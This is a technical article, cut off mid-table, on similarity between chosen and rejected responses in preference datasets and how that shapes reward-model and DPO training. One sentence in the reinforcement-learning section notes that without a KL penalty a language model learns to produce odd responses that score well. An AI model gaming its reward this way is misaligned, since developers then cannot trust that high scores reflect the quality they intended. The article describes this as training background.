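# Similarity between chosen and rejected responses in preference datasets, and what it reveals about the learning signal

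## How preference pairs train reward models and language models

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two responses and a label for which response is better. A prompt with its chosen and rejected responses is called a preference pair. Developers use these datasets late in training, once a language model can already produce fluent text, to steer it towards the answers people want. In some pairs the two responses differ in only one place, while in others they share no words, and how similar they are affects what a model can learn from them.

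UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which a language model rated other models' answers, contains both nearly identical pairs and very different ones. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each. In the first, the prompt asks for a creative replacement for the word "INSERT" in a sentence about brainstorming. The chosen response is "We need to INFUSE a few more ideas into the brainstorming session." The rejected response differs only in having "to" in place of "into", and the rater gave both 8.0. In the second, the user asks the model to forget all earlier prompts and respond with OK. The rater gave the chosen response, "OK.", a 10 and the rejected response, "Sure, I can do that. How can I assist you today?", a 2.

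In the second pair, only one response follows the instruction, but the two also differ in length, in tone and in whether they end with a question. The label doesn't show that following the instruction was what decided the preference. The responses in the brainstorming pair have only one difference, which is easy to find and probably a real one (in English you infuse something *into* something else), but the rater's scores give no reason to prefer either response. Working out which pair a model learns more from requires looking at how training uses a pair.

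### From a pair to a score

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the response so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine these probabilities, to lower a loss, which measures how far the output is from what the developers want. The gradient gives the slope of the loss for each parameter, and each update changes the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

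Preference training usually follows supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Every token of an example is a target, and the loss falls as the model gives each one a higher probability. A preference pair instead shows which of two responses was preferred. The older way to use these pairs is to train a reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes this approach as background to its own method. Developers take the fine-tuned language model, add a small layer that outputs a single number, and train the whole model to score chosen responses higher than rejected ones.

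The link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. If r is the score of a response, the probability that a rater prefers the chosen response is

P(chosen preferred) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The reward-model loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

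loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the reward model scores the chosen response 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2. The difference is 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability drops to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. The loss pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down with a strength equal to one minus the probability. That strength is 0.73 for the pair in the wrong order and 0.27 for the pair in the right order. It is under 0.05 once the chosen response leads by 3, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin contribute very little to training.

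Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would have given the same loss as 1.2 and 0.2. Zhao (2026) proves in *From Approximation to Emergence* that adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged. A reward score therefore has no absolute meaning, and a pair doesn't show whether its chosen response is good. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that both responses may be wrong, with the chosen one only less wrong than the other.

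The Bradley–Terry model also allows for disagreement between raters. If the true difference in reward between two responses is 1, raters will pick the worse one 27% of the time. Real raters disagree about that often. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites agreement of 76% on a summarization dataset and 73% on general instructions. Labels that are reversed or close to random are usually called label noise. Shen and colleagues simulated it by swapping chosen and rejected with the same probability for every pair. Natural noise is probably less uniform, and under the Bradley–Terry model it should be concentrated in pairs whose responses are about equally good.

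### Training on pairs directly

Once developers have a reward model, they can use it for reinforcement learning. The language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and updates make high-scoring responses more probable. A penalty keeps the language model close to a reference model, which is a frozen copy of it from before this stage. A coefficient, β, sets the strength of this penalty. Without it, the language model tends to learn to produce odd responses that happen to score well.

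Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from a known result, that the penalized problem has an exact solution. For a prompt x and a response y, the best model π* is the reference model tilted towards high reward:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is whatever makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless. But take logarithms and solve for the reward:

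r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term drops out. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss, with π now standing for the model in training, gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)]).

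Each of the two terms inside σ is an implicit reward, equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the model being trained and its probability under the reference model. The reward is positive if training has made the response more probable and negative if it has made it less probable.

If β = 0.1 and the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −42, both implicit rewards start at zero because the model and its reference are the same. The loss starts at 0.69, as it does for every pair. If training moves the log-probabilities to −38 and −45, the implicit rewards become 0.2 and −0.3, their difference is 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.47. If training instead moves them to −43 and −48, the difference is 0.3 and the loss still falls, to 0.55, although the chosen response has become about twenty times less probable.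 Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement, and it matters a good deal for pairs whose responses are alike.

β fixes how far the model must move to satisfy a label. For a preference probability of 0.95, the gap between the two log-ratios has to reach about 29 when β is 0.1, and about 294 when β is 0.01, the value Pang and colleagues used. A small β therefore keeps a pair active for longer and lets the model drift further from its reference. With a large β, modest shifts already count as confident preferences, which according to Zhao can make training more sensitive to noisy labels.

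The gradient of the DPO loss has two parts, a weight and a direction. The weight is large when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly and shrinks as the ranking improves. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without it. The direction raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Together, the weight and direction determine the update the pair produces, which is its learning signal. That signal is judged by its size and by how much of it moves the model toward the preference the label was supposed to express.

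Both losses therefore depend only on the difference between two responses to the same prompt, and whatever the responses have in common largely cancels. In the brainstorming pair, both responses contain "INFUSE", the whole creative part of the task, so neither loss provides direct evidence about whether it was a good word to pick. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen sentence would have raised the probability of "INFUSE" along with everything around it. Preference training can still change that probability as a side effect, because the same parameters produce all the tokens and an update that targets "into" also affects its neighbours, but the change doesn't reflect anyone's judgement of the word.

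### Where the two responses come from

How similar the two responses in a pair are depends heavily on how they were produced. In the original DPO recipe, one model generates both responses and people choose between them. Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset is similar, with responses from a single family of language models. Responses produced in these ways tend to be phrased alike and sometimes share whole sentences.

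Another common method uses responses from several models. Lambert explains that the UltraFeedback recipe pairs the highest-rated of several responses with a lower-rated one picked at random, though ties evidently get through, as in the brainstorming pair. The developers of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 used just two models from the same series, one with 32 billion parameters to write the chosen responses and one with 0.6 billion to write the rejected ones. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which studies such strong-weak pairs, reports that chosen and rejected responses often differ a lot on the surface. Not all of that difference is instructive, since the rejected responses were longer on average, perhaps because the small models sometimes repeated themselves until they hit the length limit.

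People can write one or both of the responses in a pair. They wrote both in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which pairs replies from Reddit. In the dataset that *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes, 4,899 of 5,386 pairs consist of an expert's chosen answer and a model's rejected one. A model trained on these pairs could lower its loss by learning to recognize either the experts' expertise or merely their prose style, and the labels don't distinguish the two.

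In the last method, a human or machine editor revises a response by correcting a mistake or removing a harmful line, and the revised version becomes the chosen response. The two responses are identical except for the edits. Lambert describes a related technique that prompts one model for a poem twice, once with a constraint such as "start each sentence with the letter g" and once without it, and then pairs both poems with the constrained prompt. This also isolates a single requirement, but the two poems may have almost no lines in common.

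The responses used in these methods can be on-policy or off-policy. An on-policy response is a sample from the model in training, which reinforcement learning calls the "policy", and an off-policy response comes from anywhere else. Strictly, a fixed dataset of the model's own responses starts to go off-policy with the first update, because the update changes the model. Lambert notes that people who work with preference data use "on-policy" more loosely, for responses from the current family of models. A revised answer is a mixture, mostly the model's own text with some text from another source.

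The distinction matters for DPO because the loss depends on the probabilities the trained model assigns to responses, and the model may give an expert's paragraph a very low probability. When Rafailov and colleagues had no access to the model that generated a dataset's responses, they first fine-tuned their reference model on the chosen responses to reduce the mismatch. It is less clear how much on-policy data is needed. Work around Tülu 3, an open training recipe from 2024, supported including some responses from the model being trained, while the Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 results suggested that the contrast within a pair matters more than who wrote the responses.

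### Similar wording and similar quality

Similar responses can have a small or large quality gap, and so can dissimilar ones. The quality gap is how much better the chosen response is than the rejected one. Researchers estimate it from the difference between the two responses' reward-model scores (the reward margin) or from the ratings that came with the data. The Canberra example below is invented, and the others are UltraFeedback pairs with their ratings.

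| Wording | Quality gap | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alike | Small | "into" against "to" in the brainstorming sentence (8 and 8) |
| Alike | Large | "The capital of Australia is Canberra" against "The capital of Australia is Sydney" |
| Unlike | Small | Asked "How have you been?", a reminder that an AI has no feelings against "I'm doing well, thank you for asking!" (7 and 7) |
| Unlike | Large | "OK." against "Sure, I can do that. How can I assist you today?" (10 and 2) |

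Pang and colleagues found that about half of UltraFeedback's pairs have ratings less than one point apart. They also compared the rating gap with the distance between the two responses in an embedding model, which maps texts with similar content to nearby vectors. The two measures were negatively correlated, although one would expect them to rise together. Pang and colleagues suspect the embedding model is at fault, and they may be right, but either way neither measure can substitute for the other. Zhao warns that pairs that are "too similar" tend to get noisy labels. This is plausible when the responses are also similar in quality, but much less so for the Canberra and Sydney pair, because anyone who knows the answer will choose the same response every time.

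Researchers have proposed four ways to handle similar pairs. Some favor dissimilar pairs for training because they treat contrast between the responses as a sign of an informative example. Razin and colleagues propose removing pairs whose responses have similar internal representations in the model being trained, regardless of how similar the text is. Others build pairs that differ only in the part that makes one response better. A fourth approach keeps every pair but changes the loss so that tokens common to both responses are weighted differently from tokens that differ.

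## Measuring how alike two responses are, and how datasets differ

All four approaches depend on which pairs count as similar, but the studies behind them measure similarity differently. Some count shared words or edits, and others compare vectors or probabilities that a model computes. These measures can give conflicting results for a single pair, and they also give conflicting results for whole datasets.

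### Shared words and edits

Jaccard similarity is the simplest measure. If A and B are the sets of distinct tokens in the two responses, it is the size of their overlap divided by the size of their union:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Jaccard similarity, the share of distinct tokens that two responses have in common, can be higher for a wrong answer than for a correct paraphrase. If each word is a token, the chosen response "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and the rejected response "The capital of Australia is Sydney" share five of their seven distinct words, so their similarity is 5/7, or 0.71. "Canberra is Australia's capital city" is just as correct as the chosen response, but the two share only three of their eight distinct words ("Canberra", "is" and "capital"), so their similarity is 3/8, or 0.38.

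The result depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. "Australia" and "Australia's" don't match as whole words. If the tokenizer split off the "'s", the two would share the token "Australia", and the paraphrase's score would rise to 4/8.

Word order and repetition have no effect on Jaccard similarity. "Paris is larger than Lyon" and "Lyon is larger than Paris" score 1, the maximum, although only one is true. Synonyms count as complete mismatches. *Comparing how Large Language Models perform against keyword-based searches* (2026), a study of tools for finding research data, gives "retail" and "shopping" as an example. It also notes that a longer list on one side lowers the score, because the extra terms have nothing to match. If one response has 50 distinct words and the other has 200, their similarity can't exceed 0.25, even if every word of the short response appears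 in the long one.

Edit distance does depend on order. It is the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one response into the other, and a computer finds it by filling in a table. Let d(i, j) be the distance between the first i tokens of one response and the first j tokens of the other. Then

d(i, j) = min{ d(i−1, j) + 1, d(i, j−1) + 1, d(i−1, j−1) + c },

where c is 0 if the i-th token of the first response matches the j-th token of the second, and 1 if it doesn't. The three options are a deletion, an insertion and a substitution, which is free when the tokens already match. The table starts from d(i, 0) = i and d(0, j) = j, and its last cell holds the answer.

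Changing "Canberra" to "Sydney" takes one word edit. Changing the chosen sentence to the correct paraphrase takes six edits (five substitutions and a deletion). The three shared words don't lower the count because an edit can't move a word. Keeping "capital", for instance, would raise the total to seven. So edit distance also puts the wrong answer closer, and by a wider margin.

Some researchers count edits by character instead. Changing "Canberra" to "Sydney" then takes seven edits, and changing one shorter name to another would take fewer, though the factual error would be just as bad.

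Edit distance also depends on length. It is at least the difference in length between the two responses and at most the length of the longer one. A common correction divides the distance by that longer length, which gives a score from 0 to 1. Counting edits in words, the Sydney sentence scores 1/6 and the paraphrase scores 6/6, the same as a sentence with no words in common.

Length-normalized edit distance still doesn't measure meaning or style. In an example from *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025), GPT-4o summarized an encyclopedia article on hot dogs three times, twice as a haiku and once as a short sentence. By both plain and length-normalized edit distance, the first haiku was closer to the sentence than to the other haiku. BERTScore, which matches words by their embeddings, did better.

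### Vectors and probabilities

Embedding similarity is usually the cosine of the angle between u and v, the vectors (lists of numbers) that an embedding model produces for the two responses:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Cosine similarity equals 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. *Automatic essay scoring* (2025) recommends it for comparing the meaning of documents of different lengths, and Jaccard similarity for finding near-duplicates. A good embedding model should put the Canberra paraphrase close to the original. It will probably put the Sydney sentence close too, because that sentence has the same topic and almost the same form.

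A high cosine similarity can have many causes, and the score alone doesn't distinguish them. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) studies platforms where people vote on each other's statements, comparing the embedding of each participant's own statement with those of the statements they voted on. People were more likely to approve of statements closer to their own, so cosine similarity carries some information about preference. But the closeness could also come from a shared topic, wording, style or emotional tone that happens to go along with agreement. The two responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so they already share a topic, and a fairly high cosine may show little more than that both address the question.

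A fourth measure uses the reference model. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, take the absolute difference between the two responses' log-probabilities:

gap = |log π_ref(chosen) − log π_ref(rejected)|.

Log-probabilities of −40 and −42 have a gap of 2. The gap reflects the difference in the responses' probabilities more than the difference in their texts. Responses with nothing in common have a gap of zero if they are equally probable, while the Canberra and Sydney sentences may have a large gap under a model that has learned Australia's capital. Length also affects the gap, because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens and each extra token usually lowers it.

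The gap also changes with the reference model. Huang and Goyal measured one set of responses from Mistral 7B under three reference models and got average gaps of 159, 176 and 245. The texts were the same each time, so their average edit distance stayed at 526 tokens. The pairs generated by Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B have almost the same edit distance, 427 and 434, but their average gaps are 32 and 120 when each model is the reference for its own pairs.

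The CHES score of Razin and colleagues also depends on the model, since it compares the two responses using the internal representations of the model being trained.

### Cosine similarity in four public datasets

Shen and colleagues compared four datasets using all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small general-purpose embedding model. HH-RLHF, Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset, contains many more similar pairs than UltraFeedback. It also contains more than PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and LMSYS, which records people's votes between anonymous chatbots.

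The HH-RLHF result fits how Anthropic collected the data, since both responses came from one family of models. The LMSYS result fits less well, because similar pairs outnumber dissimilar ones even though the responses come from a much wider range of models than in the other three datasets. Perhaps chatbots from different companies answer ordinary questions in much the same way, or perhaps the embeddings mostly reflect the topic. Cosine similarity can't distinguish between these explanations, but applying a word-based measure to the same pairs would help.

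Shen and colleagues tried several other embedding models and found that the resulting distances were highly correlated. This makes the comparison between datasets more trustworthy, but values from different models aren't interchangeable, because two models can rank pairs in nearly the same order while one gives consistently higher values. They treated pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.8 as dissimilar, and the same cutoff could select a very different share of the data with another embedding model.

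They also removed examples longer than 512 tokens, so their results describe only the shorter examples in each dataset. Embedding models have length limits too. By default, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 uses only the first 256 word pieces of a text, so two long responses that begin alike and end differently can look more similar than they are.

HH-RLHF stores each chosen and rejected response together with the conversation that led up to it, which is the same for both. Anyone who compares the stored texts without removing that conversation will count it as similarity between the responses.

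### Why word overlap and edit distance rank datasets differently

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares four datasets built from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts, so differences in subject matter can't explain its results. In the first dataset, Llama 3 8B answered the prompt, GPT-4 Turbo revised the answer, and the revision became the chosen response. In the on-policy dataset, Llama answered twice and GPT-4 Turbo picked the better answer. The off-policy dataset used responses by other models that UltraFeedback had already rated. In the fourth, a stronger model wrote an answer from scratch, which was always the chosen response.

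| Dataset | Average Jaccard similarity (tokens) | Average edit distance (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| Revised answers | 43.11% | 1,108 |
| On-policy, judged | 39.06% | 1,258 |
| Stronger model preferred | 24.35% | 1,607 |
| Off-policy, judged | 18.05% | 1,203 |

The revised pairs are the most similar on both measures. Pairs of ordinary Llama answers come within about four percentage points of them on Jaccard similarity and 150 characters on edit distance, though D'Oosterlinck and colleagues call the margin wide.

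The revisions aren't especially small either. If two responses have equally many distinct tokens, a Jaccard similarity of 43% means that about 60% of each response's vocabulary also appears in the other. And 1,108 characters is about 180 English words. GPT-4 Turbo had instructions to copy everything it didn't correct, but also to make the answer clearer and more engaging. In one example, Llama has to judge how relevant "A restaurant in Paris" is to a table of five restaurants, and it writes that two of the five are in Paris. GPT-4 Turbo corrects the number to three, but also adds unnecessary praise of Paris as a culinary capital.

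The off-policy pairs share the fewest words by a clear margin, but turning one response into the other takes fewer edits than it does for the on-policy pairs. Response length is a likely reason. For example, UltraFeedback's "OK." and "Sure, I can do that. How can I assist you today?" have no words in common, so their Jaccard similarity is zero, but they are only 11 word edits apart because both are short. Two essays on the same subject could share most of their vocabulary and still be hundreds of edits apart.

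Suppose the longer response averaged 1,600 characters in the off-policy pairs and 2,000 in the on-policy pairs. Dividing the average distances by these hypothetical lengths gives about 75% and 63%, which would make the off-policy pairs more distant, in agreement with Jaccard similarity. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues didn't report response lengths, so readers can't check this from their figures. DPO on the off-policy pairs shortened Llama's answers by an average of 158 characters, and DPO on the on-policy pairs lengthened them by 341. This suggests that the off-policy responses were shorter, but it's weak evidence because the change also depends on whether the chosen or the rejected response in each pair was longer.

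Word order may also contribute. When one model answers a question twice, it may make the same points with the same vocabulary in a different order. Jaccard similarity and edit distance would then both be high, as with the Canberra paraphrase. Normalizing edit distance by length would help separate the effect of word order from that of length. If the on-policy pairs were still further apart after normalization, length couldn't fully explain the difference.

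D'Oosterlinck and colleagues filtered their revised pairs by length, discarding revisions that were much longer or shorter than the original. These large changes mostly occurred because GPT-4 Turbo had misunderstood the task. The filter removed some of the pairs with the largest edit distances, so part of the measured similarity comes from the filter rather than the revision.

### How the origin of a pair affects its similarity

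Pairs from one model should be more alike than pairs from two, and Huang and Goyal's main comparison supports this. They used 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts and measured edit distance in tokens. Pairs from a single model had average distances between 370 and 526, while pairs that combined Gemma 2 9B with Mistral 7B averaged 542. The pattern is less consistent when the models from their additional experiments are included.

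| Source of the responses | Average edit distance (tokens) |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 229 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 370 |
| Llama 2 7B | 427 |
| Llama 3 8B | 427 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 434 |
| Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B | 466 |
| Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B | 490 |
| Mistral 7B | 526 |
| Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B | 542 |

Two answers from Mistral are further apart, on average, than one answer from Mistral and one from Llama 3. The choice of model can therefore matter more than whether the responses come from one model or two. Length probably explains some of this too. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday instructions, Gemma 2B's answers averaged 1,224 characters and Llama 2's averaged 1,502. Gemma's answers are shorter by less than a fifth, but its edit distance is lower by almost half, so Gemma 2B may also vary its answers less.

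The distance between responses also depends on how researchers choose each pair. For the single-model pairs, Huang and Goyal sampled five responses and kept the ones with the highest and lowest reward-model scores. For the two-model pairs in the table, they took one response from each model. The best and worst of five are likely to differ more than two random samples would, so the table probably understates how alike two answers from one model usually are. When Huang and Goyal used the same prompts and Mistral responses but chose pairs with their DCRM metric, which also favors short distances, the average distance fell from 526 to between 339 and 410, depending on the reference model.

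In UltraFeedback, the rejected response is chosen at random. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) describes three candidates for each prompt, with responses coming from several models. The rejected response may come from a model that writes much like the one that produced the chosen response, or from one that doesn't, which helps explain why the dataset contains both the brainstorming pair and the "OK." pair.

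Editing produces the closest pairs when the edits are narrow. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) describes Code-Preference-Pairs, a dataset of over 55,000 pairs of programs whose creator deliberately inserted bugs into the rejected program in each pair. The chosen program also has explanatory comments that the rejected one may lack. In some pairs, the two programs do the same thing and differ mainly in their comments, so knowing how the dataset was made isn't enough to know how its pairs differ.

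### Figures from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on preference data often reports lengths, counts or reward scores, but less often reports how similar the two responses in a pair are. One exception is *VaPR* (2025), which introduces a dataset for models that handle both images and text. It compares the word-level edit distance and length difference between chosen and rejected responses with those of four earlier datasets. The VaPR dataset has the lowest values on both measures by design, since its rejected responses are close variants of the chosen ones with deliberate errors.

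*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* reports an average cosine similarity of 0.117 between chosen and rejected responses in the Tülu 3 preference data, measured with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. It attributes such low values to large surface differences between the responses. But 0.117 is surprisingly low for two answers to the same prompt, which should at least share a topic. The figure may be a cosine distance, which is one minus the similarity. That is only a guess, but if it is right, the similarity is 0.883 and the responses are close, which is the opposite conclusion about a widely used dataset. Either way, the figure isn't comparable with Shen and colleagues' results, which come from a different embedding model.

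Similar reward scores don't necessarily mean similar wording, because reward scores measure quality. Djuhera and colleagues found that in HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings, the differences between chosen and rejected reward scores cluster around zero. They suggest that many of its responses are nearly identical, but the score differences alone don't show this.

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that chosen and rejected responses in HH-RLHF have nearly identical distributions of cosine similarity. It calculates the distributions separately for each group, so they don't measure the similarity within pairs. The two groups also have similar average lengths, 956 characters for chosen responses and 940 for rejected ones. In Tülu 3, chosen responses average 443.9 tokens and rejected ones 441.3, and the two groups' vocabularies are almost the same size. Shuffling the rejected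 responses among the prompts would leave all of these group statistics unchanged, even though most of the new pairs would contain unrelated responses.

### What a dataset's documentation should report

A useful report on similarity specifies the exact measure, because "edit distance" could count edits in words, tokens or characters, with or without normalization. The edit distances of 1,108 from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues and 542 from Huang and Goyal, for example, are in different units. For embeddings, the report should specify whether a number is a similarity or a distance. It should also name the tokenizer or embedding model, including the version, and the reference model used for any log-probability gaps.

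Developers should describe which text they compared, including whether they removed the prompt and earlier turns of the conversation, whether they dropped long examples, and where the embedding model truncated the examples they kept. They should also say whether they removed tied pairs, as Shen and colleagues did for LMSYS, because ties may well be more common among similar responses.

Response lengths are easy to report and make the other numbers much easier to interpret. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) gives average lengths of 2,057 tokens for chosen and 2,337 for rejected responses in the Skywork preference data, about five times those in Tülu 3. An edit distance is never smaller than the difference in length, so Skywork's average edit distance must be at least 280 tokens, the difference between its two averages. That is more than the 229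 for Gemma 2B's pairs, assuming similar tokenizers. Averages don't fully show how well lengths match within pairs, so the documentation should include the length difference for each pair. VaPR also reports how often the chosen response is longer, separately for short and long answers.

Dataset developers should report whether responses appear in more than one pair. The dataset in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* has 5,386 pairs but only 2,357 different chosen responses, so each chosen response appears in about 2.3 pairs on average. The pairs aren't independent observations, because one unusual expert answer can lower the similarity of two or three pairs at once.

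Finally, the documentation should show the whole distribution of similarity, ideally with a separate curve for each source when a dataset combines several. Tülu 3's preference data draws on more than seven other datasets, and an average over all of them may not describe any of them. Averaging even two pairs can hide how much they differ. The brainstorming responses from UltraFeedback have a word Jaccard similarity of 11/12, or 0.92, and the "OK." responses have a similarity of 0. Their average is 0.46, close to the 43% of the revised pairs, although one pair is a near-duplicate and the other has no words in common.

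## What a nearly identical pair contributes to a training update

Reward models and DPO both learn from the difference between two responses. A nearly identical pair tends to change a reward model only slightly, but in DPO a single changed word can still produce a sizeable update, which can also change the probability of the words the responses share. A reward model with two features is enough to show the basic effect.

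### A reward model with two features

Suppose a reward model describes each response by two numbers, its features φ, and scores it with a weighted sum, r = w·φ. One step of training on the Bradley–Terry loss, with a learning rate of 1, changes the weights w by

update = (1 − σ(margin)) × (φ(chosen) − φ(rejected)),

where the margin is the chosen score minus the rejected score. If both weights start at zero, every pair has a margin of 0, and the factor in front is 0.5.

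| | Chosen | Rejected | Difference | Update | Size of update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close pair | (1.0, 0.50) | (1.0, 0.48) | (0, 0.02) | (0, 0.01) | 0.01 |
| Distant pair | (1.0, 0.50) | (0.4, 0.80) | (0.6, −0.3) | (0.3, −0.15) | 0.34 |

Both pairs start with a margin of zero, but the distant pair's update is about 34 times as large. The margins then differ by an even larger factor, because the difference between the responses affects both the size of the update and how much that update changes the pair's margin. After one step, the margin is 0.225 for the distant pair and 0.0002 for the close pair. Training on the distant pair alone reaches a margin of 2 in 18 steps, while training on the close pair alone would need about 21,000.

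A margin of 2 corresponds to a preference probability of 88%. The close pair reaches it only if the second weight grows to 100, since 100 × 0.02 = 2, whereas the distant pair reaches it with weights of 2.67 and −1.33. At a weight of 100, a difference of 0.05 in the second feature changes the score by 5, which is enough for a preference probability above 99%. The model would then assign extreme preference probabilities to any two responses that differed slightly on that feature. In practice, developers would stop training long before this, and other pairs would push the weight back down if the feature ranked those pairs wrongly.

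Training on the distant pair also affects the close one. Once the distant pair reaches a margin of 2, the negative second weight gives the close pair a margin of −0.027, which is the wrong order. The close pair's loss is then 0.707, only slightly above the 0.693 it would have at a margin of zero, so there is little pressure to fix the mistake.

The imbalance shrinks as training goes on. At a margin of 2, the distant pair's update has fallen to 0.08, and beyond a margin of about 4.2 it is smaller than the close pair's initial 0.01. If training lasts long enough, close pairs therefore account for a growing share of the total update.

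Real reward models also end in a linear layer, which turns the language model's vector for a response into a score. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, show that the size of this layer's gradient is exactly the prediction error, 1 − σ(margin), times the distance between the vectors for the chosen and rejected responses. For the rest of the network, they derive only an upper bound, which assumes that the network responds smoothly to small changes. They therefore also measured how sensitive the score difference was to all the parameters together. In Gemma 2B, the correlation between this sensitivity and the distance between the vectors was 0.93. In Llama 3.2 3B, it was 0.68 at the start of training and 0.93 later.

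Unlike the two-feature model, a real network can also change its features, so it can learn to move the two vectors apart instead of putting a very large weight on a tiny difference.

### Shared words before and after the first difference

A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the DPO update adds the gradients of the chosen tokens, subtracts those of the rejected tokens, and multiplies the result by β and the pair's weight.

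| Part of the sentence | Preceding text | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| "We need to INFUSE a few more ideas" | The same in both responses | Nothing |
| "into" against "to" | The same in both responses | A push towards "into" and away from "to" |
| "the brainstorming session." | Contains "into" in one response and "to" in the other | Whatever fails to cancel |

The shared opening words cancel exactly because the model predicts the same tokens from the same text in both responses. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *TAB-PO* that the pair therefore provides no direct correction if the model gives a correct word in that opening too low a probability.

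At the first token where the two responses differ, their gradients cancel only partly. A language model gives every possible token a raw score, called a logit, before computing probabilities. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits is a vector with 1 for that token and 0 for the others, minus the vector of current probabilities. Both responses have the same preceding text, so the probabilities are the same and cancel, leaving +1 for "into", −1 for "to" and 0 for everything else. These values don't depend on the length of the shared opening or on how confident the model already was. So a one-word difference doesn't make this contrast small in DPO, whereas a small distance between vectors does make the gradient small in a reward model. Two long, unrelated responses usually contribute many more terms, though.

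After the point where the two responses differ, the words they share follow different text, so their gradients may no longer cancel completely. How much remains depends partly on how predictable the words are. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, note that the absolute values of a token's logit gradient add up to 2(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. That is 1.6 for a token with a probability of 0.2, but only 0.02 for one with a probability of 0.99. The model can probably predict "session" after "the brainstorming" in either sentence, so there is little gradient to cancel. More would remain if the Canberra and Sydney sentences both continued with "which lies inland", because "inland" is much more likely after Canberra.

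Li, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization* that shared tokens make DPO less able to tell the two responses apart, because training raises a shared token's probability in the chosen response and lowers it in the rejected one. But when the text before the token is nearly the same in both responses, little is lost if these changes nearly cancel, because the label gives little reason to change the token's probability. A large net change is more worrying, since it affects the probabilities of words that the rater may not have cared about.

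Fodeh and colleagues call this problem "gradient dilution". They study models that extract information from text and write it in a fixed format, where a chosen and a rejected output may differ in one label and share all their brackets and field names. The tokens that determine whether the output is correct make up about 20% of the output in a dataset of patient messages and 13% in one of scientific abstracts. Ordinary conversation also contains filler. In *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that 69 distinct tokens make up 86% of what the chosen and rejected responses in HH-RLHF share.

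Counting tokens probably overstates the dilution, because a closing bracket that the model predicts with near certainty has almost no gradient. *ConfPO* (2025) measured the gradients of individual tokens in Llama 3 8B and found that a few tokens had much larger gradients than the rest. It sampled only ten sentences for each kind of response, and it measured the gradients before the subtraction.

### How both probabilities can fall

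The same parameters produce both responses, so raising the probability of one also affects the other. Let g₊ be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability and g₋ the gradient of the rejected response's. One DPO step moves the parameters by C(g₊ − g₋), where the positive number C combines the learning rate, β and the pair's weight. If the step is small, the change in a log-probability is approximately the dot product of its own gradient with this movement:

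change in chosen log-probability ≈ C(|g₊|² − g₊·g₋)

change in rejected log-probability ≈ C(g₊·g₋ − |g₋|²).

*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) calls this dependence gradient entanglement. Subtracting the second line from the first gives C|g₊ − g₋|², which is never negative. To this approximation, the margin between the two log-probabilities never shrinks, but the chosen response can still become less probable, or the rejected one more probable. The table shows three possible outcomes with C set to 1.

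| g₊ | g₋ | g₊·g₋ | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | +0.50 | −0.75 | +1.25 |
| (1, 0) | (1.5, 0.2) | 1.5 | −0.50 | −0.79 | +0.29 |
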